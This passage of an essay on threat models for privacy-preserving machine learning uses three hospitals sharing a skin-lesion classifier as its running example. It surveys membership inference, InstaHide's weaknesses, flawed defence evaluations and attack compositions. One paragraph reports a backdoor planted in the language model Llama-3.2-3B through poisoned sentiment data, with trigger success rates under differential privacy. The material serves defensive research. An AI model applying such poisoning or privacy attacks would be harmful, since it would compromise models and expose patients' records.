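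Carlini and colleagues also proved limits that apply to every scheme of this kind. Suppose a model trained on encoded data can reach 51% accuracy on a task with two answers. If all the labels are swapped and the data is encoded again, a model trained on the new encodings will behave differently, so the two sets of encodings must differ detectably. A chain of datasets, each differing from the next in a single record, connects the original dataset to the swapped one, so at least one pair of neighbours in the chain must differ detectably too. The proof shows that an attacker can distinguish two such neighbours with an advantage of the order of 1/n over guessing, where n is the number of records, even if the differing records have the same correct label. This rules out secrecy as strong as encryption provides, but not differential privacy, which allows an attacker a small advantage.

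Another theorem covers schemes that encode pictures separately from their labels and support many unrelated tasks. The attacker trains a classifier for each task and runs them all on one encoding. Together, the answers (for example, that the picture shows an animal, outdoors, at night) identify the original. An encoding made for a single task can avoid this attack by replacing each photograph with its correct label, but anyone who can do that for new photographs already has a classifier for that task.

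### Privacy defences tested on average records

Many privacy defences have no proof, and researchers judge them by running a membership attack on a standard dataset. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates the weakness of this test with a deliberately bad defence called "name and shame", which announces whether one person was in the training data and reveals nothing else. In a test on 50,000 records, the true-positive rate of an attack against it can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 1/50,000, so the defence passes even though it gives the named person no privacy.

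Ordinary models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure how well the likelihood-ratio attack worked on each picture. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of members on average but detected the most exposed picture 99.9% of the time.

They then retested five published or well-known defences. For each one, they planted 500 records of a kind the defence seemed likely to protect badly, and adapted the attack where the defence required it. The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with DP-SGD (training with clipped gradients and noise) and an undefended model for comparison.

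| Defence | How it works | Standard test | Adapted test | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Mainly, returns random probabilities in the right order | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps the training loss from falling too low | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | Teaches the final model each record's answer from models that never saw that record | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| MoCo | Learns most of what it knows without labels | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
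| DFKD | Trains the final model on synthetic pictures | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| DP-SGD with little noise | Limits each record's influence | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| None | | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |

DFKD leaked the least of the five defences in the standard test but the second most in the adapted one. To attack HAMP, Aerni and colleagues ignored its random probabilities and checked whether the model still gave the right label for 18 shifted or mirrored copies of a picture.

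SELENA comes with a proof that its ensemble reveals nothing about a record to someone who queries only that record. The proof does not cover queries on similar records. If a mislabelled photograph has a near-duplicate in the data, some of the models that answer for the duplicate have learned the wrong label and pass it on. The attack found 52.7% of the planted records because each record's duplicate was in the data only about half the time. When the duplicate was always present, the attack found 99.7%.

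DP-SGD did best even though its noise was so low that the proved ε exceeded 10⁸, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. That result comes from one dataset. No known adaptive attack on a finished DP-SGD model beats the standard one, but a better attack may still appear. The protection was also fragile, since raising accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8% increased leakage from 9.5% to 63.2%.

Later work has examined how consistent such tests are. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) used 300 planted mislabelled pictures, on which repeated runs of the same attack were expected to agree more than on ordinary members. Agreement on ordinary records can be poor. Jebreel and Sánchez cite a study of six leading attacks in which two runs of the same attack typically shared less than 40% of their flagged records. A single test that fails to flag a patient's photograph is therefore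 weak evidence that the photograph is safe.

### When a defence changes another risk

Adversarial training, the usual defence against evasion, can make membership inference easier. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Song, Shokri and Mittal for this effect. It also cites earlier work that traces such side effects largely to overfitting and memorisation. The effect probably occurs because adversarial training fits the model to many altered versions of each training picture, which gives every picture more influence on the model.

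Amulet is a software library for measuring such side effects. It contains attacks and defences for eight kinds of risk and can test a defence against attacks the defence was not designed to stop. Many results depend on the data. For example, adversarial training raised the accuracy of attribute inference by only about two percentage points on census records, and the results on photographs of faces were inconsistent.

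On the face data, model extraction seemed to become easier with stronger adversarial training. The stolen copy agreed with the original on 87.9% of inputs under the mildest training and 99.7% under the strongest. But the original's accuracy had dropped from 81% to 66%, and a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer is easy to copy. Adversarial training can also disable some fingerprinting methods, which identify a stolen model by its decision boundaries.

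Some defences help against two classes of attack. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B, a language model they fine-tuned on 67,349 sentences to tell positive opinions from negative ones. The table shows how often the trigger worked with and without differentially private training.

| Poisoned records | No defence | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
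| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 at ε = 1. Waheed and colleagues relate the pattern to group privacy, under which protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. The formal limit is much looser than the protection they measured. At ε = 1, it allows 67 records to multiply a probability by up to e⁶⁷, which is too loose to be useful. The protection at 67 records is therefore an experimental result, and the experiment used a standard attack that was not adapted to private training. Earlier studies of smaller models disagree. One attributes the protection to clipping alone, and another found that private models can be more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones.

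One attack can also help another. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, combined attacks on trained image classifiers. In one combination, the attacker measures how much adversarial noise is needed to change the model's answer, which tends to differ between members and non-members of the training set. Adding this measurement to the model's output raised the accuracy of membership inference on CIFAR-10 from 66.4% to 85.1%. The same technique raised the accuracy of property inference from 89.0% to 96.0%.

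Property inference also helped with attacks on individual records. Once the attackers knew how common an attribute was in the training data, they could assemble balanced examples for attribute inference, which raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 89.4%. If the attribute has two values, 50% is no better than guessing, so much of this gain may come from fixing an attack that had not worked. Correcting membership guesses in a similar way raised accuracy less, from 63.1% to 66.9%. These accuracies are averages, so they are little evidence of how reliably an attacker could make confident claims about particular individuals.

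Liu and colleagues did not cover attacks made during training, but *Truth Serum* showed that poisoning can expose other people's records. Defences also conflict during training, since secure aggregation hides poisoned updates from the server. These findings support testing defences together, but the effects are too irregular for a designer to predict from a diagram of which defence affects which attack.

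### Which assumptions are hard to change

The evidence that late changes are hard to make is indirect. Some of it comes from a known result about secure computation that Carlini and colleagues apply to InstaHide. In that scheme, each hospital would send its encoded data once and take no further part. A dishonest server could then combine hospital A's encodings with data it made up and train new models as often as it liked, learning how A's data behaves in combinations A never agreed to. Secure computation prevents this, but it needs more than one round of messages. If the hospitals decided later that the server might cheat, they would need a protocol in which they stay online, because no better encoding would help.

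Adding robust aggregation to a system built on secure aggregation is similarly difficult, because the hospitals would have to show the server their updates or compare them using cryptography that takes a lot of computation.

Other assumptions are easier to revise. Aerni and colleagues point out that developers can use the same DP-SGD software for strict and loose privacy by changing its settings. The overhead of stronger assumptions can also fall, as it did when *SIMC* removed most of the communication that *Muse* needed.

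Releasing encoded photographs or model weights is harder to reverse than building the system, because the hospitals cannot recall what others have downloaded. This is a reason to settle the threat model before release, but release may come long after design. The fourth premise therefore holds mainly for assumptions about who sees the messages, who may break the rules and who may collude. A designer has to settle these first, and can adjust the noise level or the limit on queries later.

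### The objection from differential privacy

Differential privacy seems to make modelling the attacker unnecessary, because its guarantee covers every dataset and every record, whatever the attacker's knowledge or computing power. On this view, a designer who speculates about attackers is likely to repeat InstaHide's mistake and would do better to choose a small ε.

This is right about the attacker's methods and background knowledge, but the designer still has to decide who may see the data before noise is added, and whether the guarantee should cover a photograph, a patient or a whole hospital. The guarantee does not extend to model extraction or property inference, and Waheed and colleagues know of no defence with a theoretical guarantee against property inference. If the hospitals need an ε in the thousands to keep the model accurate, they must again rely on tests with particular attackers.

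### Are worst-case attackers worth the accuracy?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that fear of unrealistic attackers leads developers to sacrifice accuracy for nothing. They consider membership inference on predictive models a real threat only if five conditions hold together:

- Membership would disclose something sensitive that the attacker could not plausibly have known already.
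- The model does not overfit much. Its accuracy on training data is at most 10 percentage points higher than on new data.
- The model is good enough to use, with an accuracy within 5% of the best available.
- At least 95% of the records that the attack flags are members, even when only 10% of candidates are.
- The attack costs less than training the model did.

To meet the 95% condition at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack has to find at least 17% of members. The likelihood-ratio attack found only 8.4% on CIFAR-10, so about 90% of the records it flagged would be members. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) similarly treats as realistic an attacker who has one finished model and cannot train any others.

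Jebreel and colleagues' conditions suit an outsider who only queries the model, but a participant can do more. In *Truth Serum*, planting eight copies of a record raised the share of members found to 59%, well above the required 17%, although the attacked models were less accurate than the conditions require. The limit on computation is also doubtful for small models. Training 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 took about 26 hours of computing, far more than training the target took, but an insurer could easily manage it.

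Jebreel and colleagues also argue that a record can reveal a hidden attribute with certainty only if the dataset covers the whole population, in which case everyone already knows who is in it. Otherwise, a patient can claim that the matching record belongs to somebody else. That claim is plausible when the records match on age and postcode, but not when they match on a long list of genetic variants. An insurer also doesn't need certainty to raise a premium.

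Even so, the objection is a reason to describe attackers more carefully. A designer who assumes the worst about everyone may add noise to stop an attacker who does not exist, and the noise can make a classifier less accurate, so that it misses melanomas. Aerni and colleagues offer a sensible middle course: test on natural data, but look at the most exposed records in it.

### Attackers who use simple means

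The phishing pages in Apruzzese and colleagues' study evaded detection through cropped logos and changed lettering, and showed no sign of gradient-based methods. The researchers learned which tricks mattered by looking at real attackers. A designer who knows about cropping will test different alterations from one who thinks only of small changes to pixel values. The study therefore supports modelling the attacker, though not with the mathematics that researchers usually prefer.

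Attacks on privacy are also harder to observe. A phishing page stays in a log for researchers to inspect, whereas membership queries to a clinic's model may look like ordinary use. A difficult attack becomes simple once somebody publishes the code. Carlini and colleagues released a program that breaks InstaHide encodings and needs adjusting only for picture size, so later attackers don't need to understand how it works.

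### Attackers nobody thought of

No list of attackers is complete. *Curation Leaks* (2026) attacks the selection of training data, a step that the hospitals could easily forget. An attacker could reliably tell that specially designed records were in the private data that guided one image-based selection method. Such records helped the attacker little against another method, TRAK, because it averages them with thousands of others.

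*FRAME* scores attacks on a system by combining the owner's answers to a questionnaire with success rates from published experiments. Shapira and colleagues tested it on six real systems and report that its rankings agreed well with experts' analysis. It helps an owner decide what to fix first but, like any tool that works from a list, it gives no score to attacks missing from its catalogue.

A threat model can avoid part of this problem by describing access instead of methods. A limit on what the server can access holds for every calculation the server might perform, including ones nobody has invented yet. Designers can still overlook a form of access, so they should write down what they have excluded to let users check whether the exclusions fit their own situation.

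### A threat model for the three hospitals

The hospitals want to keep their patients' photographs and participation secret, and they want correct diagnoses. They assume that an outside company runs the server and may cheat, and that at most one hospital would help it spy on the others. The table shows what follows from the access they grant each attacker.

| Attacker | Access | Goal | Design choice |
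|---|---|---|---|
| Server operator | All messages, and control of the model it sends out | Reconstruct photographs | Secure aggregation; each hospital checks the model it receives and compares it with the others' |
| Hospital that helps the server | Its own masks and noise, plus the sum of the updates | Learn about another hospital's patients | Each hospital adds more than its share of the noise |
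| Clinic | Many queries, and perhaps a patient's photographs | Membership | Differential privacy for each patient, not each photograph |
| Thief | The model's parameters | Membership | Protection built into training, since query limits no longer apply |
| Person who supplies a photograph | Any change that leaves the lesion recognisable to a doctor | A false "benign" | Staff take the photographs; tests include cropping and stickers |

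The assumption about collusion determines how much noise each hospital adds. Let V be the noise variance that the privacy guarantee requires in the sum of the updates. If no hospital helps the server, each can add V/3. If one might help, the other two have to supply V between them, so each hospital adds V/2. If two might, each has to add V. Compared with no collusion, the standard deviation of the total noise is about 22% higher with one possible colluder and 73% higher with two. The hospitals can calculate this before they write any software, and decide whether protection against collusion is worth the lost accuracy.

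The choice is harder for poisoning, because one hospital among three can shift the average a long way even with secure aggregation and limits on the size of updates. If the hospitals consider deliberate poisoning a serious risk, they should let a trusted party inspect the updates, or train separate models and combine their predictions by vote. If they rely instead on contracts and records of where each photograph came from, they can keep secure aggregation, but they should list a hidden backdoor as an accepted risk. Each hospital can also test the finished model on photographs it has kept back, though this is unlikely to reveal a secret trigger.

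If the hospitals add adversarial training against altered photographs, they should repeat the membership tests afterwards, using planted records that resemble their most unusual patients. Amulet cannot yet test adversarial training and DP-SGD together, so they would have to build this test themselves.

Before any of these decisions, a hospital should decide whether to join at all. It may regard the share of malignant lesions among its patients as a business secret, and none of the protections in the table is designed to hide such a fact about a whole dataset. If that secret matters more to the hospital than a better classifier, it should not join.
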